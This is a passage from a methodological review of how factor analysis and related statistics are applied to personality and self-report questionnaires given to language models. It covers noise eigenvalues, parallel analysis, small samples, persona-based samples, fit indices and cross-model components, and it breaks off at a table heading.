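For 240 items and 25 models, p/n is 9.6 and its square root is 3.10, so the largest noise eigenvalue is about 4.10², or 16.8. That is 7% of the variance for a factor that doesn't exist. Other combinations give the following results:

| Items | Models | Largest noise eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 6.5 | 10.8% |
| 60 | 50 | 4.4 | 7.3% |
| 60 | 244 | 2.2 | 3.7% |
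| 240 | 25 | 16.8 | 7.0% |
| 240 | 50 | 10.2 | 4.2% |
| 240 | 244 | 4.0 | 1.7% |

A popular rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. This rule doesn't work with 240 items and 25 models. The 24 non-zero eigenvalues must add up to 240, so they average 10. Even in random data the smallest of them is about 4.4, so a researcher who followed the rule would keep all 24 factors.

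Components in real data can easily exceed the noise level. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, which gave a table of 50 models and 45 scores. For a table of that size, the formula gives a largest noise eigenvalue of 3.8, or 8.4% of the variance. The first component explained 47.1%, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Chance can't explain the first, though an eigenvalue doesn't indicate whether a component reflects a trait or a response style. The second is less certain, because noise alone could produce a component with 12.2% of the variance if the 50 models were really 25 pairs with identical scores.

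### Parallel analysis

In practice, researchers estimate the noise level by simulation instead of using the formula. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the method, which Horn introduced in 1965:

1. Generate random data with as many rows and columns as the real data, but with no relations between the columns.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues, and repeat this many times.
3. Keep the first factor if the largest real eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of the largest random ones.
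4. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second random ones, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

Horn originally used the average of the random eigenvalues instead of the 95th percentile. A later version shuffles each column of the real data separately, which removes the correlations between items but keeps each item's distribution of answers. This suits inventories given to models, because models often choose the same one or two points on the scale for most of their answers.

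*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which looks for a general ability factor in AI benchmark scores, includes a case where parallel analysis and the Kaiser criterion disagree. In a set of six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, above the Kaiser cutoff of 1. Parallel analysis rejected the second factor because the 95th percentile from 10,000 shuffled datasets was 1.92. For another set, with four models and four benchmarks, the paper says that parallel analysis could not be applied and presents its two factors as purely descriptive.

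Parallel analysis performs well in simulations. When it errs, it usually keeps too many factors. In a simulation by Finch, cited in *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020), it was less effective for items with only two response options. This is a concern for true-or-false inventories such as the MMPI-2.

Parallel analysis assumes that the real rows are as independent as the random ones, and pooling repeated runs of the same models violates that assumption badly. If 25 models answer 240 unrelated items 15 times each and never change an answer, the 375 rows are 25 rows copied 15 times. They have the same eigenvalues as the original 25 rows, and 24 of those eigenvalues lie between about 4.4 and 16.8. Random data with 375 independent rows have a largest eigenvalue of only about (1 + √(240/375))², or 3.2. All 24 noise eigenvalues exceed it,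 so parallel analysis reports 24 factors even though the items are unrelated.

Real answers vary somewhat between runs, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Contreras's data included repeated runs of each model, and parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. Contreras interpreted most of them as small method factors and chose the number of factors on other grounds. If the random data used for comparison had 375 independent rows, the repeated answers alone could have produced many of the 19. Averaging each model's runs first, then comparing the result with random data that have one row per model, avoids this problem.

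A large number of independent rows can also lead to too many factors, because the noise level falls as the sample grows and even trivial correlations between items are enough to produce factors that exceed it. In *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), parallel analysis of a very large dataset suggested 21 factors, while the Kaiser criterion suggested five.

Results can also go wrong when items outnumber models. For the HEXACO inventory, with 100 items and 31 models with complete data, Plisiecki and colleagues' parallel analysis kept 30 dimensions, the most that 31 models can have. A correct comparison can't give this result, because the real eigenvalues and the random ones each add up to 100, so the 30 nonzero real ones can't all be larger than their random counterparts. The other 70 are zero apart from rounding error, and the software probably counted some of them as passing the comparison.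 The error doesn't affect the questionnaire's score, which uses only the first component, but the count of 30 is not evidence about the structure of HEXACO in language models.

### Ways round a small sample

The simplest solution is to estimate no loadings. Researchers do this whenever they add up ratings in the ordinary way, with each item's weight fixed at 1 or −1. They could also weight the items by loadings from a large human sample. Either method works for a single model, but both assume that the items relate to the trait in models as they do in people, which is usually what a factor analysis is meant to test.

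A small sample can at least test loadings fixed in advance. Fixing the 60 loadings in the Big Five example reduces the free parameters from 130 to 70. But each predicted correlation is still hard to refute. If human loadings correctly imply a correlation of −.42 between two items, the correlation observed in a sample of 25 models will fall anywhere from −.70 to −.03 in 95% of samples. Strong evidence therefore has to come from many pairs of items combined.

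Another option is to analyse scale scores instead of items, as Plisiecki and colleagues did. Five trait scores have only ten correlations between them, compared with 1,770 for 60 items, and 25 models are enough for maximum likelihood to work. This is a reasonable way to test whether traits are related, but it can't show whether the items in each scale belong together. If the scales lack reverse-keyed items, response bias will also make their scores correlate.

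Using scores can also hide the problem of a small sample without solving it. Plisiecki and colleagues estimated the weights for each questionnaire from the same models. For the coping inventory, for which only two models had complete data, they replaced the other 48 scores with zeros. One bad column out of 45 can't account for a component that explains 47.1% of the variance, but it does mean that the component contains almost no information about coping.

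Regularized estimation limits how closely the estimates can follow the sample, which adds some bias but reduces noise. In a paper also called *Exploratory factor analysis with small sample sizes*, Jung compared a regularized method with ordinary least squares and generalized factor analysis in simulated small samples. The regularized method recovered the factors best when there were relatively many, ordinary least squares did better when there were few, and generalized factor analysis did very poorly. Jung recommends regularization unless the researcher can expect a small number of factors. The number of factors is unknown for language models, so it makes sense to try both regularization and ordinary least squares and distrust any factor that appears in only one set of results.

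A Bayesian analysis combines the sample with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. Suppose two items correlate at .70 in people, and a researcher who expects models to be similar sets a prior of .70 with a standard deviation of .20. In 25 models the observed correlation is .40, with a standard error of about .17. Weighting each figure by its precision gives a combined estimate of about .52. This estimate is more stable than .40, but the prior has pulled it toward the human value. If the question is whether models have the same structure as people, such a prior assumes part of the answer. A prior centred on zero avoids this but makes real factors look weaker.

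The remaining option is to find more models, most easily by adding open-weight variants, since many people publish further-trained versions of the same base model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Only six were trained from scratch, and the rest derive from those six. If further training left the answers to an inventory unchanged, the effective sample size would be six. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .40 would then be −.61 to .91, instead of the −.04 to .71 calculated from 21 models.

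Model names don't always reveal these relationships. The same paper's tests, which compare models' parameters, indicate that Llama-2-70B and miqu-1-70b, a leaked Mistral model, are not independent. Such tests need access to the parameters, so they don't work on proprietary models.

Related models are still worth adding when they answer differently. On Plisiecki and colleagues' first component, where scores ranged from −10.3 to 8.1, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 13 points apart. The models in each pair are separate products from the same company, though, and a lightly modified copy of a base model may differ much less from the original. A researcher who can add ten models will usually learn more by choosing one from each of ten new developers than by choosing ten new versions of Llama.

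## Factor structure when one model answers as many personas

A researcher can ask one model to answer as many different people instead of looking for more models. A thousand persona prompts give a thousand rows of data, and those rows differ far more than repeated answers to one prompt. Researchers have used such samples to test whether human personality factors appear in a model's answers. The results depend on the personas, the model and the standard used to judge success.

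### Why repeating the inventory is not enough

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and colleagues gave the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any persona. At each temperature tried (0, 0.5 and 1), most items got the same answer in every run. The correlation between an item that never varies and any other item is undefined, because the formula divides by the item's standard deviation, which is zero. The researchers therefore could not run a factor analysis.

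They then tried to create variation by fixing the answer to the first item at one of its five options and letting the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. This gave 100 questionnaires per model. However, if the temperature was zero, as it was in their persona experiments with the GPT models, five starting answers can produce only about five different questionnaires. A correlation matrix computed from five distinct rows has at most four non-zero eigenvalues, which is too few for five factors.

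Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They used no personas, but drew a different temperature between 0 and 1 for each run to get more variation. The prompt contained two whole inventories, the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits. GPT-4 Turbo still gave identical answers to some items in all 401 runs, including "not at all like me" for every item about sadistic cruelty, so the researchers had to leave that model out of the factor analyses.

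The other two models varied more, but their answers to the dark-trait items shared too little variance to justify a factor analysis. On the HEXACO, an exploratory analysis suggested five factors for GPT-3.5 and seven for GPT-4. The first factor for each model consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, so it looks more like a response style than a trait. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the analysis with 401 runs at each of ten fixed temperatures and again found no sensible structure.

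Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in language models at all. Their data can't support such a broad claim, because only temperature and chance differed between runs of the same model. A calm person who filled in the same inventory 401 times, with a few slips each time, wouldn't produce a neuroticism factor either. They acknowledge that their analysis treats a model as a population, and that the factors couldn't be estimated if a model is more like an individual.

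The study also shows how total scores can mislead. Among people, honesty-humility correlated with the four dark traits at −.33 to −.57, as expected. The varying temperature could have produced GPT-4's correlations of −.22 to −.24, which would otherwise look like modest evidence of validity. More middling answers would lower a high honesty score and raise a low dark-trait score. For GPT-3.5 the correlations were positive, at .40 or .41 for all four traits. Such similar values suggest that the four dark scales were all measuring the same thing.

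### CFI and RMSEA

Peereboom and colleagues also ran confirmatory factor analyses, and readers need two indices to interpret the results of such tests. Both start from the chi-square, which measures how far the correlations implied by the factor model are from the observed ones. If the factor model is right and the sample is large, the chi-square should be close to its degrees of freedom, the number of variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters. For 60 items and five correlated factors, this is 1,830 − 130 = 1,700. Anything above that is excess, and the two indices put the excess on different scales:

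RMSEA = √[excess / (degrees of freedom × (n − 1))]

CFI = 1 − excess / excess of a baseline in which no items correlate

RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI, the comparative fit index, measures the share of a baseline model's misfit that the factors remove, so higher is better. Sühr and colleagues use the common cutoffs of .06 or less for RMSEA and .95 or more for CFI.

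Suppose a factor model fitted to 501 respondents has a chi-square of 4,700 on 1,700 degrees of freedom, an excess of 3,000, and the baseline model has an excess of 12,000. RMSEA is √(3,000 / (1,700 × 500)) = .06, which indicates acceptable fit, but CFI is 1 − 3,000/12,000 = .75, which indicates very poor fit. If the items hardly correlate, the excess might be only 2,000 for the baseline model and 1,000 for the factor model. CFI then falls to .50, but RMSEA improves to .03. A low RMSEA can therefore result simply from weak correlations among the items.

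Personality inventories often miss the usual cutoffs for good fit even in people, so a fair test of a language model compares it with a human sample as well as with the cutoffs. In Peereboom and colleagues' human sample, the HEXACO had an RMSEA of .07 and a CFI of .75. The analysis produced no comparable values for the two GPT models. It returned factor correlations above 1, which are impossible, for GPT-3.5 and did not reach a solution for GPT-4.

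### The case for persona samples

Serapio-García and colleagues make the most thorough case that scores from persona samples can be reliable and valid. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each model answered two Big Five inventories, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, and 11 scales of emotion, aggression, values and creativity, 419 items in all. The researchers used the same 1,250 combinations of persona and wording with every questionnaire, so they could match scores by combination and correlate them across questionnaires.

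They set several criteria in advance for calling a trait validly measured. All three reliability coefficients had to reach .70. For convergent validity, a trait's scores on the two inventories had to correlate at .60 or more. For discriminant validity, this correlation had to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least .40 on average. The scores also had to relate to the 11 other scales about as they do in people.

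These are some of the average correlations between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI:

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .20 | .09 |
| Llama 2 70B | .00 | .03 | −.02 |

Seven of the 18 models met both the convergent and the discriminant standard, although two of the seven, Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, fall just below the discriminant cutoff in the paper's summary table. Training mattered most. None of the six base models, which were not further trained to follow instructions, met both standards. Among the others, larger models usually did better.

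Correlations with other scales were also often as expected. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity. In another experiment, the researchers added trait adjectives to the personas at nine levels, which for extraversion ranged from "extremely introverted" to "extremely extraverted". In 11 of 12 models, the rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score averaged at least .80. Scores on the other traits changed much less.

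The better models interpreted trait language consistently across two inventories with different items, and they could express a requested trait without changing all the others equally. A model that merely tended to choose high numbers couldn't produce this pattern.

The discriminant results are less impressive than they appear, because the criterion is how much more strongly two measures of the same trait correlate than measures of different traits. GPT-4o passed easily even though its scores on supposedly different traits correlated at .42 on average. A model can therefore pass even if its personas differ mainly in how likeable or well adjusted they are, as long as the two measures of each trait agree closely enough.

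### Fifty personas behind 1,250 rows

Each of the 50 personas appears in 25 of the 1,250 rows, once for each pairing of five introductory phrases (such as "Thinking about the statement,") with five ways of presenting the answer scale.

Serapio-García and colleagues report that the scores were robust to changes of wording. If so, a persona's 25 rows are nearly identical, and the effective sample size is not much above 50. If wording had a large effect, as Schwager and colleagues later found in smaller models, it could have inflated the correlation between the two inventories for a reason unrelated to the persona. The same wording appeared with both, so a phrase that raised a score on one could raise it on the other.

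The main result holds with a smaller sample. With 50 independent rows, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .90 is .83 to .94, which is still very high. But for a correlation of .42, the interval is .16 to .63, compared with .37 to .47 for 1,250 independent rows. Differences of a few hundredths around the discriminant cutoff therefore mean very little.

Factor analysis is affected more, and Serapio-García and colleagues considered it inappropriate for their data, partly because reusing the same personas with different instructions does not create the random variation between individuals that it needs. They also argued that they were not building a new inventory, and that the usual trait scores needed no factor analysis if those scores passed the other tests. This second argument is weaker, because high correlations between total scores don't establish that each item belongs to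 its intended trait.

They nevertheless ran an exploratory analysis "with great caution" on the 13 models whose data were suitable. They extracted five factors from the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO and named each after the trait whose items loaded on it most. Over 72% of the items had a loading of at least .30 on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with under 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral Instruct. Because the researchers named the factors after seeing the loadings, and an item could load on several, some matches would occur by chance.

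Some factors also matched the ordinary trait scores more closely than others. In GPT-4o, the correlation between factor and score was .90 for openness but only .41 for extraversion. In Llama 2-Chat 70B, the correlation for extraversion was .19, so the factor labeled extraversion was almost unrelated to the extraversion score.

### Testing the five factors directly

Sühr and colleagues used 100 personas from the same collection as Serapio-García and colleagues, with one row per persona, so repeated personas are not a problem. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered the BFI-2, both with each item presented separately and with all items in one conversation. In human samples, the items form five clear blocks, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items load in opposite directions. None of the models produced those blocks. GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to some extent, and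 the other models hardly did.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, ran a similar test with the 44-item BFI. They compared 150 generic personas, each made up of four or five random statements about a person's life, with 1,000 demographic personas based on real participants in a British survey. Each demographic persona included details such as age, sex, education, occupation and income. The human comparison sample had 123,828 people.

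The table shows how well the five-factor model fit in both studies when items were administered in isolation. Petrov and colleagues report the incremental fit index (IFI) instead of CFI, but the two have similar formulas, and higher values indicate better fit on both.

| Study and respondents | CFI or IFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Sühr: Llama 2, 100 personas | .29 | .20 |
| Sühr: GPT-3.5, 100 personas | .24 | .13 |
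| Sühr: GPT-4, 100 personas | .53 | .12 |
| Sühr: people, a different Big Five inventory | .71 | .07 |
| Petrov: GPT-3.5, 150 generic personas | .65 | .09 |
| Petrov: GPT-4, 150 generic personas | .64 | .11 |
| Petrov: GPT-3.5, 1,000 demographic personas | .57 | .06 |
| Petrov: GPT-4, 1,000 demographic personas | no solution | no solution |
| Petrov: people | .75 | .06 |

The models fit worse than people on the relative index in every case. GPT-3.5 with demographic personas matched people on RMSEA, but most of its loadings were below .50, and these weak correlations produced the good RMSEA. GPT-4 with generic personas did better than the fit indices alone suggest, because its loadings were comparable to the human ones on four traits, although almost all of its neuroticism loadings were below .40.

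Small samples also make the factor model appear to fit worse than it does. With 100 rows and 60 items, the chi-square is about a third too high, and even a correct factor model would have an RMSEA of nearly .06. Subtracting this excess would raise GPT-4's CFI in Sühr and colleagues' study from .53 to about .59. That is closer to the human CFI of .71 but still below it, and the gaps for the other two language models are much too large for sample size to explain.

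One part of Sühr and colleagues' evidence is hard to interpret. They tested each trait separately, first with one factor and then with three narrower ones, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. With one factor, the average CFI was .74 for GPT-4 and .79 for people, but GPT-4's fell to .50 with three. This shouldn't happen if the three factors can correlate freely, because a single factor is the special case in which they correlate perfectly. Perhaps the analysis kept the factors uncorrelated or failed to find the best solution. The one-factor comparison is safer, and it shows almost as good a fit for GPT-4 as for people.

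Response bias probably accounts for some of the misfit. In a separate test without personas, Sühr and colleagues compared the models with just over a million people on a 50-item inventory. They measured agreement with opposite items as the average scored answer to forward-keyed items minus the average scored answer to reverse-keyed items, which is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' equations. The difference was about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which is very unusual for a person, and 0.6 for GPT-4, which is higher than for 89% of people. Adding a factor for acquiescence brought the fit close to acceptable in human samples, but the analysis never reached a solution with the models' answers.

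Internal consistency was often excellent even though these data fit the factor model poorly. GPT-4's average alpha was .90 and Llama 2's was .85 with isolated items. Sühr and colleagues conclude that neither value can be interpreted as reliability when the factor model doesn't fit. This seems right for Llama 2 but is a little harsh for GPT-4, since the one-factor model's fit to human data was also far below the cutoff, and psychologists still use alpha for that inventory.

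The two sides disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. Serapio-García and colleagues found that a capable model's total scores agree across inventories, but even in their best models over a quarter of the items may have missed their expected factor. Sühr and colleagues and Petrov and colleagues tested the items and found a structure that was partly recognizable in GPT-4 but worse than in people. Total scores can agree well even when many items miss their expected factor, because item errors partly cancel out.

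### How much the description reveals

Responses were much less internally consistent with demographic personas than with generic ones, although Petrov and colleagues had expected the demographic personas to be more useful because each was based on a real person. With generic personas, GPT-4 reached an alpha of at least .70 on all 13 scales, and GPT-3.5 on 11. With demographic personas, the two models reached that level on only three or four scales, and some alphas were below .50.

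Alpha can be low even when the model plays its personas well, because demographic details are only weakly related to personality in people. A prompt that describes a 45-year-old accountant with two children doesn't indicate whether she is outgoing, so a sensible reader would give almost the same estimate for every person described this way. Extraversion then adds little variance to the item responses, and alpha is low. Real accountants' answers reflect differences in extraversion that the prompt leaves out.

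The trait scores also predicted the real individuals' scores poorly. GPT-4's scores differed from the person's own by 0.62 points on average, and GPT-3.5's by 0.63. If human scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7, a plausible figure for a five-point scale, guessing the mean for everyone would give an average error of about 0.56.

At the other extreme, a description can include almost everything needed to rate the persona. de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, had GPT-4 write 2,000 personas and then rate each one on the BFI-10, a version of the BFI with two items per trait. A typical persona is a 32-year-old software engineer described as a "quiet person who loves puzzles". They told GPT-4 to imagine the person and rate them in the third person. GPT-4 rated each persona ten times, with the items in random order, and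 they averaged the ratings.

A principal component analysis, a close relative of exploratory factor analysis, separated the items very cleanly into five components. Every item loaded on its own component at .84 to .97, ignoring the sign, and no other loading exceeded .21. In all five pairs of opposite items, the two items had loadings with opposite signs.

This is a much easier test than a 60-item inventory. The two extraversion items are "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable", which are close to antonyms. Five components will appear if the model treats each pair as opposites and the five pairs are not too strongly related. All ten items were also in the same prompt, so the model could make its answers consistent. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 understood the five contrasts, but two items per trait are too few to show that a wider range of behaviours varies together.

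More recent work also suggests that detailed descriptions help. The factor analyses above used models several generations old, the newest being GPT-4o. The models in Liu and colleagues' 2026 study came close to the human pattern of correlations, but they were given each person's actual Big Five answers instead of a short biography. The improvement may be due to these richer prompts or to newer models being better at role-play.

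### What a factor across personas describes

A language model can reproduce the correlations between questionnaire items seen in people without having the traits. The Big Five came from trait words, and a model learns from text full of those words. People described as quiet are often described as reserved, and rarely as the life of the party. A model that has learned these associations can read "quiet person who loves puzzles" and give a low rating for "is outgoing, sociable". If it does this for 2,000 descriptions, the items about sociability will correlate, and a factor analysis will produce an extraversion factor.

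At temperature zero, all the variation in a persona sample comes from the prompts and how the model interprets them. The sample is like a set of inventories that a novelist fills in for 100 characters. The factors would reflect how the novelist thinks personality works and which kinds of character are in the novels, but not whether the novelist is an extravert.

A model's own tendency would affect all its personas. If it made every persona one point more agreeable, the average agreeableness score would rise, but the correlations would stay the same. Petrov and colleagues saw something like this with demographic personas, whose answers leaned towards agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. This lean may well be informative about the model, but calculating the correlations for a factor analysis removes it.

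The structure across personas can even be the opposite of the structure across models. Here are invented ratings for "talkative" and "energetic" from two models:

| | Quiet persona | Sociable persona | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 and 2 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 2 |
| Model B | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 4 |

Within each model, ratings of talkativeness and energy rise together from one persona to the next, so each model would seem to have an extraversion factor. But without a persona, the more talkative model is less energetic. Adding the two ratings together would therefore be the wrong way to compare the models on extraversion, even if the persona results were good.

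Evidence that the personas themselves matter comes from de Winter and colleagues, who generated four more sets of 2,000, including one of realistic people and one of film characters. The correlations between traits changed with the set, although the same questionnaires were used throughout. Many correlations in the original set had the same sign as in published research on people, but others did not:

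| Pair | GPT-4's personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sensation seeking | −.48 | −.34 |
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −.72 | −.43 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | −.26 | .21 |
| Neuroticism and openness | .29 | −.12 |
| Extraversion and psychopathy | .50 | .01 |

The first two rows exaggerate real tendencies. The others look more like stock characters, such as the anxious artist and the charming but ruthless extravert, though the correlations alone are not enough to confirm where they come from. Five clean components can therefore appear even when the relations between the traits are quite unrealistic.

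Persona samples are still useful when the quality of the portrayal matters, such as when a company wants a chatbot to play a shy tutor or a psychologist wants to try out new items before paying participants. De Winter and colleagues recommend their method for that kind of preliminary testing.

### 252 ways to simulate the same 85 people

Even when models portray people, the correlations depend on choices that researchers rarely have a strong reason to make one way or another. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people under 252 configurations. Each configuration combined one of nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, with a temperature or level of reasoning effort, one of three amounts of demographic information, and one of three ways of presenting the items (all at once, one scale at a time or individually).

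The study measured belief in a just world, the view that people generally get what they deserve, with six items and racial preference with two. It did not use a personality inventory. Among the 85 people, the two scores correlated at .26, with a 95% confidence interval of .05 to .45. Across the 232 configurations that gave usable data, the simulated correlation ranged from −.26 to .71. A researcher could therefore report a moderate negative relationship, no relationship or a strong positive one, and defend the method in each case.

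Some of that range is sampling error, because each configuration simulated only 85 people. If every configuration had a true correlation of .21, the observed average, 232 independent samples of 85 would typically range from about −.10 to .48. The actual range is clearly wider, so the configurations do matter, but small differences between them may be due to chance. With GPT-3.5, for example, chance could easily explain why the correlation was .17 at a temperature of 0, .00 at 0.5 and .24 at 1. The drop to −.18 at a temperature of 1.5 is harder to attribute to chance.

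Some differences were also predictable. A third of the configurations gave no demographic information, so all 85 simulated people received the same prompt. In 28 of the 252 configurations, the model also answered each item in a separate conversation, so the expected correlation between the scales is zero, for the same reason as with repeated runs. These configurations fairly represent what researchers do, but they could never have recovered a relationship between people.

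No configuration was best on every measure. Cummins also checked how well each one ranked the 85 people, and the correlation between simulated and real scores never exceeded .36 on either scale. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to have slightly larger errors in the correlation between the two scales (r = .27). This may be because more detailed demographics improve the model's predictions of individual scores but also lead it to overstate the link between the two attitudes.

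Cummins recommends reporting results for every reasonable configuration in a specification curve, a chart that orders the estimates by size and marks the choices that produced each one. A researcher factor-analysing personas could plot the loadings the same way, and would also need to vary the persona set.

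## Factor structure when each model counts as one respondent

When each respondent is a different model answering without a persona, a factor describes how models differ from one another. This is closer to what researchers mean when they call one model more neurotic than another. A factor found across personas instead describes how one model portrays different people.

A factor analysis across models cannot find anything that all the models share. If every model in a panel averages about 4.6 on agreeableness, that may be the most striking fact about their answers, but the correlations won't reflect it. Developers train most chatbots to be agreeable, so a missing agreeableness factor could mean that the concept doesn't apply to language models, or that it applies to all of them about equally.

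### 244 models and one Big Five inventory

Zierahn and colleagues first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the items are relevant to a trait and cover it adequately for the population answering them. The original items, written for people, fell short, but items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient standard. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

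The five factors still did not appear. Four of the traits correlated at .92 or more, which made them nearly a single trait. In a table of five trait scores, correlations that high would mean the first component explained at least (1 + 3 × .92)/5, or 75%, of the variance. Items about belongings and parties are probably not the main cause, because this inventory had done best in the content check. The sample is also large enough to support the result. Even if resemblance within families reduces the 244 models to the equivalent of 80 independent ones, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .92 is .88 to .95.

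In the same study, differences between models account for only 3% of total score variance. This is harder to interpret, because "total score variance" could refer to several quantities. If it refers to the variance of single answers, the scores might still be somewhat useful, because the average of 60 items would have a reliability of 60 × .03 / (1 + 59 × .03) = .65 even if the other 97% were all independent noise. If it refers to the variance of repeated trait scores from the same models, only 3% of the variation would recur, and there would be no point in ranking models by their scores.

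The correlations between traits count against that second possibility. Two scores that are each 97% independent noise can't correlate above .03, so they couldn't produce the .92 unless it came from a method that corrects for noise, such as estimating correlations between factors. The 3% could also be low because the total variance includes large differences between traits, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism in nearly every model.

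Small trait differences between models would fit the results of Meyer and colleagues, who found that 56 models clustered near the middle of the scale on all five traits after response bias was removed. Such small differences would also matter for the position paper by Zierahn and colleagues, which counts differences between individuals as one of the defining features of a trait.

### One dominant component across 45 questionnaires

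Plisiecki and colleagues did not score their 50 models' answers as psychologists do. For each of the 45 questionnaires, on subjects ranging from personality and anxiety to religion and racism, the researchers:

1. kept the models that had answered every item;
2. ran a factor analysis if these models outnumbered the items (29 questionnaires) or a principal component analysis if they did not (16), and took the item weights from the first factor or component;
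3. standardized each item's answers across models, multiplied them by the weights and added them up.

In the resulting table of 50 models and 45 scores, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance. The second explained 12.0%, which is also more than the 8.4% expected from pure noise, but the third explained only 6.8%.

The 8.4% is a strict standard for the third component because it assumes that all the variance is noise. The first two components account for 59.1%. If only the remaining 40.9% is noise, the largest noise component should account for roughly 3.5% of the total variance. The third component may therefore be real, although *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, a follow-up by the same group, also places it at the noise level.

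The scoring partly produces a dominant component. Suppose one model answers 4 to four neuroticism items, two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed, and another answers 2 to all four. In ordinary scoring the bias cancels out, and both models average 3. But if models differ mainly in how readily they agree, the first component weights all four items positively and puts the two models at opposite extremes. The first component captures whatever varies most within each questionnaire, so if the same response style varies most in all of them, the 45 scores will correlate even when ordinary trait scores would not.

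The 47.1% is also a share of the variance in these summary scores, not in the models' answers. The BFI-2's own first component explained 30.4% of the variance in the answers of 39 models, and the HEXACO inventory's explained 28.9%.

### Missing answers, single answers and a fixed panel

Several of the questionnaires with the fewest complete sets of answers are about inner life. Only 13 models answered every item on inner speech, 15 did so for mental imagery and similar ways of thinking, and 16 for talking to oneself. The share of missing answers fell from 7% under the neutral prompt to 3% when the models answered as a typical human, so some models may decline to describe an inner life of their own.

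Models that decline to answer a questionnaire don't contribute to its weights, and the scoring replaces each missing answer with the average of the other models' answers. A model that doesn't answer whether it hears an inner voice therefore looks typical on that item, though it might be better to treat it as having answered no. The scores probably understate how much models differ in this respect.

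Each model answered each item once, at a temperature of 1. Three items happened to appear twice with an identical prompt. Models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases, and the two sets of answers correlated at .55. Single answers are therefore quite noisy, but combining many of them removes much of the noise. For 35 items that appeared in two different questionnaires, the models' average answers correlated at .915. The noise is a minor problem for the first component, which draws on 1,354 items, but it matters more for a questionnaire with only five or six.

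The published intervals around the models' scores show how much a model's position depends on the choice of questionnaires, but they leave out a more important source of uncertainty, the choice of models. Plisiecki and colleagues drew 45 questionnaires at random, with replacement, 1,000 times and recalculated the scores each time, but kept the same 50 models and the same item weights. For the 47.1%, a rough large-sample calculation gives an uncertainty of ten percentage points either way if the 50 models are independent, and more if they aren't. Even 37%, the lower end of that range, would be far above the noise level.

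### Large differences between models from one company

Models from the same company can be far apart on the first component. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro differ by more than half the range of scores, as do the two Gemini 2.5 models. Plisiecki and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that companies deliberately train for a position on this component. A company could still set different rules for different products, or change them between releases.

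The follow-up gives a better estimate, from 183 open-weight models, of how similar related models are. Model series explained 16–22% of the variance in its two scores. If models within a family are equally similar in a Big Five panel, the 244 models of Zierahn and colleagues would be equivalent to about 136 independent ones, rather than the 80 assumed above.

However, differences between models from the same company don't show what the dimension measures, because two such models could differ in response bias as easily as in how they describe themselves.

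### Three readings of the common dimension

A model with a high score on the first component might simply agree with more statements (response bias). Its answers might also be less skewed toward making a good impression (social desirability), or it might describe itself more readily as having feelings and sensations (claiming inner experience). More than one of these explanations could be true, and they predict similar answers to many items. For example, all three predict that a high-scoring model will agree with "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", which has one of the strongest correlations with the component (.82).

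Response bias alone would make every item correlate with the component in the same direction. The correlations actually run from .83 to −.82, but this may not rule out a tendency to agree. Seven of the ten most negative items come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS, which concerns sensitivity to reward and threat. Its standard form numbers the options from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the study kept that numbering, models that scored high on the component also agreed with those seven items, for example that criticism hurts them and that they act on the spur of the moment. The negative correlations would then rule out only a preference for high numbers.

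A few items suggest that agreement is not the whole explanation. One of the remaining negative correlations (−.65) is for a statement about usually staying calm when things go badly. Models that endorse being overwhelmed by their emotions therefore tend to reject this statement, so their responses depend at least partly on content.

#### Human ratings of the items

Plisiecki and colleagues tested the influence of content more systematically. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. The researchers could match 289 of these items to their correlations with the first component. The table shows how each rated property relates to those correlations, first alone and then in a regression with all six.

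| Property of the item | Alone | With all six |
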